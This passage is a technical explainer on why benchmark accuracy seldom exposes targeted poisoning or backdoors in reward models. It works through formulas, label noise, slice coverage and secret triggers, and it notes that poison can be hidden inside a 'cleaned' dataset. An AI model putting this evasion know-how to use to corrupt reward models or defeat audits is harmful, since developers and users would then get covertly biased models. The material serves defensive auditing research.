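# Why overall preference accuracy rarely reveals targeted corruption of a reward model

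## Reward models, preference accuracy and targeted corruption

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score as a single number. Developers use these scores to train language models to give the kind of response people prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is one of several stages in training. Because the language model learns from the scores, a fault in the reward model can reappear in the finished product, so someone who wants to influence the product has a reason to corrupt the reward model.

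Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response already known to be better. An attacker who corrupts the scores on one narrow subject leaves nearly all of those comparisons as they were, so the overall accuracy may barely change.

### From preference pairs to a trained language model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Annotators supply many of these labels, but Stanford Human Preferences, a widely used dataset, takes its labels from up- and down-votes on Reddit (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Best-of-Venom*). Collecting labels is expensive, so developers often download public datasets, which gives outsiders an opportunity to tamper with the training data.

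Training has to turn either-or labels into scores. It does so with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for language models. Suppose every response has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the probability becomes

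P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1, and a single score means nothing on its own.

The loss for each training pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

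This procedure doesn't check whether labels are right, so if an attacker swaps the chosen and rejected responses, training pushes their scores apart in the wrong direction. At first, this push is stronger than the one from an honest pair. Its size is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score. If the better response leads by one point, the push is 0.27 with the honest label and 0.73 with the swapped one. On a subject that few honest pairs cover, there may be little to correct the scores.

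Developers use the finished reward model to train the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Baumgärtner and colleagues used one of the simplest versions, best-of-N. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and fine-tuned the policy on those responses, repeating the process for three rounds. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers to a user's question. In each case the score stands in for human judgement, and Lambert warns that it is at best a proxy that can be over-optimised.

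Some current training uses no learned reward model. When a rule can check the answer, as in arithmetic, the rule supplies the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that poisoned preference labels then cannot enter that stage. Targeted corruption of a reward model is a problem when quality is a matter of preference and someone has to supply the labels.

### What the accuracy figure counts

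*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, whose format later benchmarks followed. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and accuracy is the percentage of items in which the chosen response scores higher. Random scoring would reach 50%.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), pairs each prompt in most of the benchmark with one correct response and three wrong ones. The model must score the correct one above all three, so random scores succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%. An accuracy of 75% is therefore halfway from chance to perfect with two responses, but two thirds of the way with four.

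From here on, overall accuracy means the share of all benchmark items on which the labelled-best response gets the highest score, with every item weighted equally. Public leaderboards calculate their headline figures slightly differently. RewardBench averages the scores of its sections and gives one section half weight. RewardBench 2 gives equal weight to six domains of very unequal size, so an item in a small domain affects the headline figure more than an item in a large one. Leaving out these weights makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

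Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. A chosen response that scores a hundredth of a point above the rejected one counts as much as one that scores five points above it, so a corruption that shrinks the gap without reversing it leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Corruption everywhere and corruption in one place

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates two broad aims. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model worse on everything, so that nobody can use it. NIST notes that these attacks can usually be detected with ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy, because the damage is large and general. The other aim is to change the model's output only on a small set of inputs that the attacker has selected. NIST divides these attacks into those on individual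 samples, on a subpopulation of inputs that share some features, and on inputs that contain a planted pattern. Here, targeted corruption means poisoning of any of these three kinds that is meant to change a reward model's preferences only on inputs the attacker chose.

The target may be something that turns up in ordinary text. Baumgärtner and colleagues picked six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make a language model mention the name more often and in a chosen tone, favourable or hostile. Without altering any existing label, they added new pairs in which a reply that mentioned the name in the right tone was preferred to another reply. They had a language model write the planted replies so that each stayed close to the original preferred one. A company could do this to promote a product or disparage a competitor's. A viewpoint can also be the target. *Adversarial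 Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a tenth of the preference pairs were poisoned ones that favoured a negative stance towards AI. The pairs trained the language model directly, with no separate reward model, and the preference carried over only partially to the model's responses to new prompts.

Corruption can have a broad or narrow target. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the internal features of reward models, flips the labels of safety-related pairs to impair a reward model's judgement of safety while preserving its general abilities. Safety is a whole section of RewardBench, so anyone who looked at that section's score would have a fair chance of noticing. Corruption aimed at a single brand would be harder to notice this way, because RewardBench has no section for individual brands.

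The alternative is a trigger, a string or feature that must be present in the input for the corrupted preference to appear. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) appended a secret word to some prompts in a harmlessness dataset and swapped the labels on those pairs. They wanted a reward model that would score the harmless response higher on a normal prompt and the harmful response higher when the word was added to the end. An attacker can choose a string that no ordinary user would type, so no ordinary benchmark would contain it. Rando and Tramèr could measure the effect because they knew the word and added it to every prompt in their test set.

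An audit depends on the overlap between the corruption's target and the benchmark. The target slice is the set of benchmark items whose ranking the corruption can change, and coverage is the slice's share of all items. An item that mentions the subject is not necessarily in the slice. If both responses praise a brand equally, a bias toward praise of that brand will not change their ranking. With a secret trigger, the slice is normally empty, in which case the corruption does not change overall accuracy, however large the benchmark is. The statistical problem arises with natural targets, where the slice is small but not empty.

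### What a statistical test can find

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection, which makes a benchmark score an estimate of the model's score on the whole collection. The same model would score a little higher or lower on another draw. Two models that are equally good over the whole collection will therefore usually get slightly different scores on any one benchmark, and an auditor who sees a gap has to decide whether chance alone could have produced it.

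A hypothesis test is a rule for making that decision. It starts by assuming the null hypothesis, which here is that the two models have the same true accuracy. The auditor calculates the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption, and rejects the null hypothesis if the probability is below a threshold fixed in advance, conventionally 5%. This threshold is the false alarm rate, so at 5% the test will flag about one in twenty pairs of equally good models in the long run. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real differences.

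A missed detection occurs when a test fails to detect a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when one exists, so a test with 80% power misses such a difference one time in five. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of the population prefers the second. A sample of 100 people would show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 would show one only about 30% of the time. Experimenters commonly aim for 80% power and call a test that falls short of it underpowered.

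Power always refers to a particular size of difference, since large differences are easier to find than small ones. Turned round, the same calculation gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a test with a given number of items and given error rates will find with the chosen power. This quantity belongs to the test, and it can change while the models stay the same. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) retells the example and adds that neither the model nor the questions became more accurate. (The trick is of little use with a standard reward model, which has no random sampling step and gives the same response the same score each time.)

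An auditor's conclusion from a test that finds no difference should depend on the test's minimum detectable effect. If the benchmark can reliably detect differences of three points and the test finds none, the auditor has reason to think the true difference is smaller than about three points, but has learned almost nothing about whether there is a difference of half a point.

### Two baselines

The best baseline for measuring a drop in accuracy is a clean reward model, trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poison. Researchers who plant the poison themselves can easily train one, and both Baumgärtner and colleagues and Rando and Tramèr compared their poisoned models with a model trained on the untouched data. An auditor can then compare the two models item by item on the same benchmark. Miller recommends this where practicable because models tend to do well and badly on the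 same questions, so the comparison cancels much of the shared variation. A clean model is harder to get outside the laboratory, because an auditor who knew which pairs to leave out would already have found the attack. Even a model trained on exactly the right data would differ from the suspect model because of randomness in training.

The auditor can fall back on a published score. Miller gives a formula that needs only the two scores and their standard errors, and it works even if the two reports used different random subsets of the questions. But the auditor has to check which model the published score came from. If the supplier measured it on the suspect model after the poisoning, rerunning the benchmark will reproduce the score and prove only that the file is the same. If it came from a similar model by another developer, the two models will differ in training data, size and much else,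 and any of these differences can move accuracy on items unrelated to the target. Such movement, whatever its cause, is called off-target change.

### The running example

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks 75% of the 1,000 response pairs in a benchmark. An attacker then corrupts its preferences on one narrow subject. Eight of the pairs (0.8%) cover that subject, and accuracy on them drops from 75% to 25%. The model's rankings of the other 992 pairs don't change, which is the assumption most favourable to the auditor.

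| Items | Number | Ranked correctly before | Ranked correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target slice | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| All others | 992 | 744 | 744 |
| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 750 | 746 |

The attack works on the slice itself, where 25% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. (With four responses, guessing would give 25%.) The model now gives the worse response the higher score three times out of four. A fall this large is plausible, since Rando and Tramèr report one from 75% to about 30% on prompts that contain their trigger, with 4% of the training data poisoned.

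Overall accuracy, meanwhile, falls from 75.0% to 74.6%. Would an auditor who had only those two figures, or even the complete list of right and wrong rankings behind them, have any reason to suspect an attack? If not, how large would the benchmark have to be to provide one?

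## How large a drop a targeted corruption causes

The 0.4-point drop in the running example equals the drop in accuracy on the target slice multiplied by the slice's share of the benchmark. This calculation assumes that the corruption doesn't affect the other 992 items and that every label is correct. Without these assumptions, the drop can shrink to zero, and the corrupted model's score can even rise.

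### The drop formula

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the target slice and accuracy on all other items. Let s be the coverage, a the accuracy on the slice and b the accuracy elsewhere. Before the corruption,

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Afterwards the two accuracies become a′ and b′, while s stays the same because the benchmark has not changed. Subtracting the new total from the old one gives

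drop = s × (a − a′) − (1 − s) × (b′ − b).

The difference a − a′ is the swing, the fall in accuracy on the slice. The difference b′ − b is the off-target change, c, which is positive when the model gets better at the other items. So

drop = s × swing − (1 − s) × c.

In the running example s is 0.008, the swing is 0.50 and c is zero, which gives 0.004, or 0.4 points.

Accuracy on the slice cannot fall below zero, so the swing cannot exceed the model's original accuracy there. If a model starts at 75% accuracy on a slice containing 0.8% of the items, an attack on that slice can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A drop in overall accuracy is also hard to interpret because different causes can produce the same drop. A 50-point swing on 0.8% of the items and a 5-point swing on 8% of them both lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points, and so does a general decline of that size unrelated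 to an attack.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) makes the same split for poisoned classifiers, between target damage, the harm to performance on the inputs the attacker chose, and collateral damage, the harm everywhere else. The attacker wants plenty of target damage and no collateral damage. With only 126 poisoned examples, the attack raised the error rate on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to 74%, while accuracy on the other photographs stayed close to that of a clean model. An auditor who relies on the overall score needs to know how large the remaining difference is.

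### Off-target change

In the running example the other items make up 99.2% of the benchmark, so a one-point change in accuracy on them moves the overall score 124 times as far as a one-point change on the slice. The drop disappears when (1 − s) × c equals s × swing, that is, when

c = 0.004 / 0.992 ≈ 0.4 points.

If the corrupted model ranks four more of the 992 other items correctly than it did before the attack, it gets 748 of them right along with 2 of the 8 slice items. Its total is 750, the same as before the attack. If accuracy on the other items instead falls by 0.4 points, the overall drop is 0.8 points, and an auditor who blamed all of it on the attack would overestimate the damage by a factor of two.

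Gains of this size are easy to get. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for mislabelled pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 human preferences. They trained one model on the original pairs and another on a repaired version, with the labels swapped on 2,890 pairs and 974 pairs deleted, about 2.4% of the data. (They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, and measured accuracy by how often the model's implied score put the chosen response ahead.) Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. The half-point gain comes from one full training run per version, so part of it may be luck, but it is larger than the gain needed to hide the corruption in the running example. Someone could publish a cleaned copy of a popular dataset with a few poisoned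 pairs in it, and the gain from the cleaning could hide the drop from the poison.

In the brand experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the clean reward model scored 72.6% on ordinary held-out pairs from Reddit, and the models poisoned to favour praise of a target averaged 72.8%. On pairs from HH-RLHF, the clean and poisoned models both scored 71.8%. Few ordinary pairs can involve targets such as Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, so these scores almost entirely measure accuracy on unrelated pairs.

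### Which items can change

Suppose a corruption only adds a fixed bonus to the score of every response that praises a certain brand. Real corruption is less tidy, but this simple case is enough to show which items belong to the target slice. If both responses get the bonus, or neither does, the gap between their scores stays the same, so the ranking can change only when exactly one response praises the brand.

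The condition is similar for items with one correct response and three wrong ones. The correct response and at least one wrong response must differ in whether they have the property. If all four responses praise the brand, the item does not help the auditor detect the corruption.

An attacker may also restrict the corruption to certain prompts, for instance by favouring hostile responses only when the user asks about refugees. The corruption then affects only items where the prompt is on that subject and the responses differ in hostility, so a keyword search for the subject will overstate the size of the affected slice, sometimes by a lot.

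### When the corruption agrees with the label

A successful attack on a reward model need not drive accuracy on the targeted slice towards zero. Someone who corrupts preferences wants responses with a certain property to win, and the benchmark will sometimes label such a response as best, so the corrupted model will still get those comparisons right. Jagielski and colleagues' attack differs because its purpose is to cause wrong answers, so its success would drive accuracy towards zero.

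In the extreme case, the bonus is so large that the response with the property always wins. The model then ranks a slice item correctly only when the labelled-best response has the property, so its accuracy on the slice equals the share of such items in the slice. The table applies this to a benchmark of 10,000 two-response items with 80 in the slice, where the model ranked 75% correctly before the attack, both on the slice and elsewhere.

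| Slice items whose labelled-best response has the property | Slice items correct before | Slice items correct after | Overall accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 74.40% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 60 | 20 | 74.60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 74.80% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 60 | 64 | 75.04% | −0.04 |

The running example matches the 25% row. In the 50% row, the model has become completely predictable on the subject, and the drop is half as large as in the 25% row. In the 80% row, the score goes up.

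The corruption changes many more rankings than that rise suggests. If the model's original mistakes were spread evenly over the slice, it had ranked 48 of the 64 agreeing items and 12 of the 16 disagreeing ones correctly. The corruption turns 16 wrong rankings into right ones and 12 right rankings into wrong ones. So 28 of the 80 rankings change, more than a third of the slice, but the number of correct rankings rises by only four, and people rarely investigate a rise in accuracy.

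The attack tested by Baumgärtner and colleagues could lower or raise benchmark accuracy, depending on the pairs in the benchmark. For each test prompt they had the original preferred reply, the original rejected reply and a planted reply that praised the target. On HH-RLHF, their clean reward model scored the planted reply above the preferred one 30.5% of the time, and the poisoned models did so 95.2% of the time. If a benchmark labelled the preferred reply as best in these pairs, accuracy on them would fall from 69.5% to 4.8%. The clean model scored the planted reply above the rejected one 63.0% of the time, and the poisoned models did so 96.7% of the time. If a benchmark labelled the planted reply as best in these pairs, accuracy on them would rise by almost 34 points. The two effects would cancel in a slice with about one pair of the first kind for every two of the second.

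The safety section of RewardBench has 740 items, and Lambert and colleagues label a refusal as the better response in 490 of them. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the better response is a helpful answer. A corruption that made a reward model always prefer refusals would put its accuracy on this section at 66%, whatever its accuracy was before. ArmoRM, the highest-scoring open model in their comparison, ranks about 90% of these items correctly when each counts equally, so it would lose 24 points. UltraRM-13b often prefers compliance with dangerous requests and gets only about 58% right. The same corruption would raise its score by 8 points, even though it would then reject every helpful answer to the 250 harmless questions.

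### Reversals and score shifts

Most corruptions will be weaker than the extreme case. Accuracy changes only when a corruption reverses which response in a pair scores higher, so the drop in these cases depends on how far apart the scores were beforehand.

Suppose the rejected response has the property in all eight slice items of the running example. The model ranks six of these items correctly, scoring the better response higher by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 points. A bonus of 0.2 points reverses none of these rankings, so accuracy does not change. A bonus of one point reverses two and lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The bonus has to exceed 2.5 points to reverse four and produce the full drop of 0.4 points.

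A bonus too small to change benchmark accuracy may still affect training. Benchmark builders look for pairs with a clear winner. The easiest chat items in RewardBench, for example, compare responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. But in best-of-32 training, all 32 candidate responses come from the same language model and are often about equally good. If the top two scores differ by 0.1 and only the second-ranked response praises the brand, a bonus of 0.2 moves that response into first place, and the policy learns from it.

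How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the policy mentioned the target in the intended tone increasingly often, and in at least 10% of its top-ranked responses after three rounds of training. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the poisoned reward model preferred the planted reply to the original preferred one in at least 82.8% of pairs. The exception, an attack on Coca Cola, succeeded at 71.4%. In their set-up, a corruption strong enough to change the policy also reversed most of the relevant pairs, so an auditor with such pairs would have detected it. They suggest that weaker corruptions might succeed with more rounds of training. Tests that use the size of the reward gaps between replies can detect some shifts that accuracy misses.

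### What label errors do to the drop

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. Now suppose a share η of the items are mislabelled, meaning that the labelled-best response is not actually the best. Let p be the model's true accuracy, the share of items on which it scores the best response highest.

On a two-response item the benchmark gives the model credit in two situations. Either the model prefers the better response and the label is right, which happens with probability p × (1 − η), or the model prefers the worse response and the label is wrong too, which happens with probability (1 − p) × η. This assumes that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labels' mistakes. Adding the two gives

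measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η) × p.

If a random fraction η of the labels are wrong, measured accuracy is η + (1 − 2η) × true accuracy. The first term is the same before and after the corruption, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other, leaving the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2η. If 20% of labels are wrong, true accuracies of 75.0% and 74.6% are measured as 65.0% and 64.76%, a drop of 0.24 points instead of 0.4.

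Items with four responses lose less. When the label is wrong, the model gets credit only if its favourite is the particular wrong response that carries the label. If label errors fall evenly on the three wrong responses, the chance of that is one in three, so

measured accuracy = p × (1 − η) + (1 − p) × η/3 = η/3 + (1 − 4η/3) × p.

The drop shrinks by the factor 1 − 4η/3, which is 0.73 when η is 20%. Errors may not fall evenly across the wrong responses, since a wrong response that misleads an annotator may well get a high score from the model too. If every label error lands on the wrong response the model scores highest, the factor goes back to 1 − 2η. If errors land only on responses the model never picks, the factor is 1 − η.

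If the noise stays the same, the number of items a test needs is proportional to the inverse square of the drop, so multiplying the drop by 0.6 multiplies the required sample by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The noise does stay the same if the auditor compares two models item by item on two-response items, because a wrong label credits the wrong model but does not change whether the models disagree. An auditor who has to compare two separate scores needs about 3.4 times the original sample, because a score near 65% varies more from one set of items to another than a score near 75%.

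| Label error rate η | Measured drop, two responses | Measured drop, one of four | Sample needed with two responses, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 6.3 |

If the corruption changes nothing outside the target slice, only label errors inside the slice affect the measured drop. Wrong labels on the other 992 items affect both scores equally and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This is a problem for the auditor, because a benchmark's labels can be accurate on average but unreliable on the eight target items.

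### How reliable the labels are

The most reassuring evidence about RewardBench's labels comes from a small check in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models and drew 50 RewardBench items from those that their ten best models most often got wrong. If RewardBench had many bad labels, they should have been concentrated among these items. Three doctoral students who specialise in language processing judged each item, and their majority verdict agreed with the label on 49 of the 50. Still, one disagreement in 50 is statistically compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 11%.

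A much larger audit found more label problems. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models. They flagged a label as suspect if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with it, which was the case for 5% of the items. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' opinions on the disputed answers. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. Together, those figures imply that between 6% and 7% of all the items have wrong or disputable labels.

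The flagged items are unevenly spread across categories. In RewardBench, Land and Bikel flagged fewer than 1% of the reasoning items and 4% of the safety items, but 13% of the ordinary chat items and 10% of the hard chat items. They also flagged 21% of the precise instruction-following items in RewardBench 2 and 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. In one item on Japanese business etiquette, an answer with the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings was labeled better than a sound alternative. A brand or political viewpoint is more likely to come up in chat than in code, so labels in a target slice are probably less accurate than the benchmark's average.

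These rates are hard to reconcile fully with the 98% agreement. Part of the explanation may be that the reward models Ahrabian and colleagues trained were modest in size and failed many items because the items were difficult, which would leave few mislabelled ones in a sample of 50. Land and Bikel's panel included the strongest models of its time, so their disagreement with a label is stronger evidence that the label is wrong. But the panel's verdicts come from models rather than people, and Land and Bikel warn that a flag marks an item for review and does not establish the correct answer.

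Many of the errors come from how builders produce labels. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort responses into accurate and inaccurate ones for the factuality items of RewardBench 2. A mistake there can leave an item with two accurate responses or none, and the formula for four responses covers neither case. Human experts can catch more errors, but they are expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, which tests models that handle images as well as text, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid specialist annotators $250 an hour. They discarded comparisons on which the three annotators split or saw no difference. They also discarded 40% of the knowledge and mathematics items because a response had reached the right final answer by flawed reasoning, which a check of final answers alone would have missed.

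Datasets of raw human preferences are noisier than any of these benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at 60% to 70% for older test sets, including Anthropic's, because annotators disagree with one another. A perfect model scores 1 − η, so these ceilings imply label error rates of 30% to 40%. At a 40% error rate, a drop that would be 0.4 points with error-free labels shrinks to 0.08 points, and detecting it takes 25 times as many items. The ceilings may be somewhat too low, since Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean model reached 71.8% on the helpfulness pairs of HH-RLHF. However, that model was trained on the same annotators' choices and may have learned some of their mistakes.

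Song and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, check the labels of randomly chosen HH-RLHF test pairs. It judged 18.4% of the labels wrong, an error rate that would multiply the required sample by about 2.5. The 18.4% figure depends heavily on which model judges the labels. When they also gave the pairs to models from two other companies, any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but all three models agreed on only 38 of those. The models disagree partly because some are stricter than others about calling a label wrong, and some of the pairs may have no right answer.

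Correcting even a small share of the labels can change measured accuracy by more than the attack does. When Song and colleagues removed the 191 confirmed errors, about 2% of the test set, their baseline model's accuracy rose from 68.45% to 69.19%. The model had not changed, yet the rise was almost twice the drop in the running example. An auditor who compares a new score with a published one therefore has to make sure that both were computed with the same version of the labels.

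## How many benchmark items touch the attacker's target

The running example sets coverage at 0.8%, but an auditor has to find the real figure by searching the benchmark. Benchmark builders sort items by the skill tested, such as mathematics or safety, and don't count how many mention a particular company or political cause. Coverage can range from zero to a third of the benchmark, depending on the target.

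### What the benchmarks contain

RewardBench has 2,985 items in 23 subsets, which Lambert and colleagues group into four sections.

| Section | Items | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval Easy 100, Length 95, Hard 95; MT Bench Easy 28, Medium 40 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT Bench Hard 37; LLMBar Natural 100, Neighbor 134, GPTInst 92, GPTOut 47, Manual 46 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals Dangerous 100, Refusals Offensive 100; XSTest Should Refuse 154, Should Respond 250; Do Not Answer 136 |
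| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM Math 447; HumanEvalPack C++, Go, JavaScript, Java, Python and Rust, 164 each |

Most of the names belong to older test sets, which supplied the prompts and many of the responses. AlpacaEval and MT Bench test chat models, LLMBar collects comparisons designed to fool a language model acting as judge, and HumanEvalPack pairs correct programs with buggy ones. Mathematics and code make up 48% of the items. A company or a political cause is most likely to come up in the two chat sections, which together contain 814 items.

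RewardBench 2 is smaller, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people typed into a chatbot and agreed to share through the WildChat project, and no earlier benchmark had used them.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Chatbot users | They contain factual errors |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Chatbot users, with a constraint added | They break the constraint |
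| Math | 183 | Chatbot users | They reach a wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, a dataset on when to decline a request | They comply when they should decline |
| Focus | 495 | Chatbot users | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | The builders, helped by AI models | They are wrong, while several other answers are right |

A third benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. The paper's text gives 183 for chat, but its table gives 129, and Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) also count 129 distinct cases in *Beyond Rubrics*. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong responses, written in different styles, which makes nine comparisons per prompt and 11,943 in total. That total makes the benchmark look larger than it is, because a subject that none of the 1,327 prompts raises is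 unlikely to appear in any of the comparisons.

Newer benchmarks are of similar size. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 pairs built from a dataset of personal questions, with 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and 1,074 on society and culture. *RMGAP* (2026) started from 3,371 candidate prompts, mostly from existing test sets, and ended with 1,097 instances. The human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is much larger, with 16,038 pairs according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Its prompts and preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models.

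Running several benchmarks adds less coverage than the total number of items suggests. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench, reWordBench and M-RewardBench take their prompts from the same pool as RewardBench and change the style, spelling or language. A subject missing from that pool will be missing from all four benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also scored 17 reward models on several benchmarks and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. These benchmarks evidently give similar results about which models are good in general, but the correlations don't show whether any of them contains the attacker's subject.

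### Counting the slice for a named company

An auditor who suspects a particular target can count its slice in three steps:

1. Write the target down as a rule about prompts and responses, for example "the response speaks well of Pfizer".
2. Search every prompt and every response for text that fits the rule, including product names and misspellings.
3. Keep only the items in which the property separates the labelled-best response from at least one of its rivals, since the corruption cannot reorder the others.

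Counting the benchmark items that touch the target is hard because a corrupted preference can spread to similar names. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested this by replacing each target in their planted replies with a similar one, such as Merck for Pfizer, Pepsi for Coca Cola and BP for Shell. On HH-RLHF, the reward model they had poisoned to favour praise of Pfizer ranked the planted reply above the original preferred one in 94% of pairs, and still did so in 85% when the reply praised Merck instead. When they replaced Antifa with the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, the share fell from 94% to 56%. Averaged over all targets and both tones, it fell from 88% to 64%.

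Baumgärtner and colleagues read the fall as evidence that the poisoned models respond to the target's name, which is what the attacker wants. The 64% also matters to an auditor, because clean models ranked the planted replies about the original targets first in only 22% of pairs. If clean models would have ranked replies about the substitutes first about as often, much of the preference had spread to the substitutes. This comparison is rough because Baumgärtner and colleagues don't report how clean models scored the substitutes. The target slice for "Pfizer" should therefore include items about other drug companies, though the swing on those items is probably smaller. The spread makes the corruption easier to find, and a company that poisoned a dataset to promote itself might also promote its competitors.

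The third step removes many of the items that the search finds, because benchmark builders try to make the responses to a prompt alike in everything except the quality they are testing. For Precise Instruction Following, Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that obeying the constraint would be the main difference. If one response praises Pfizer, the other three probably do too. Liu and colleagues made the wrong responses in the chat part of RM-Bench by inserting factual errors into the correct ones. In their example, a right and a wrong account of Schrödinger's cat differ by one word. Such an edit would normally leave any praise for a company in both responses.

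Suppose, using invented figures, that a search of RewardBench 2 finds 20 items that mention drug companies, or 1.1% of the benchmark. In 14 of them, all four responses are equally favourable to the companies, so the relevant slice is only six items, a coverage of 0.32%. A 50-point drop in accuracy on those six items changes three rankings and lowers overall accuracy by 0.16 points. An auditor who stopped after the keyword search would have expected a drop of more than half a point.

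### Code in one programming language

RewardBench covers six programming languages, so the number of items an attack on code affects depends on the language. If an attacker trains a reward model to prefer faulty Python, the corruption can change the ranking of all 164 Python items, because each pairs a correct program with a buggy one. Coverage is 164/2,985, or 5.5%, so a fall in accuracy from 75% to 25% on those items lowers overall accuracy by 2.7 points. The same attack on PHP or C# would leave the score unchanged, because RewardBench has no items in those languages. Both results assume that the corruption stays within its language. A preference for faulty PHP might partly carry over to faulty JavaScript, as the preference for Pfizer seems to have carried over to Merck.

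Coverage depends as much on the attacker's rule as on the language. Suppose the attacker wants Python programs that import a particular package, perhaps one the attacker controls. The two programs in a RewardBench pair solve the same problem and differ by a bug, so they will normally import the same packages, and the rule will not favor either one. Coverage then falls from 5.5% to roughly zero, even though the benchmark contains 164 Python items.

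The other benchmarks have fewer relevant items. RM-Bench starts from the same 984 HumanEvalPack prompts but keeps only the 228 for which GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect program. An even split would give 38 prompts per language, but a language in which GPT-4o seldom fails would have fewer. RewardBench 2 has no code domain, so an auditor would have to search its other domains for programming questions.

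### A trigger string

Benchmark items normally don't contain an attacker's secret trigger. An attacker who picks eight lowercase letters at random has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings to choose from. A benchmark with ten million characters of text contains fewer than ten million different eight-letter sequences, so the chance that the trigger is among them is below one in 20,000. Any change in the benchmark score therefore almost certainly comes from items without the trigger.

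Some triggers are more likely to occur by accident. Attacks on text classifiers, which Baumgärtner and colleagues review, have used ordinary words, sentence structure and writing style as triggers. Such triggers can have high coverage. If the corruption acted on any response with Markdown formatting, RM-Bench would be well suited to detecting it, because the two responses differ in formatting in four of the nine comparisons for each prompt. An attacker who wants to avoid detection therefore has good reason to prefer the random string.

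### The chance that a benchmark misses a subject

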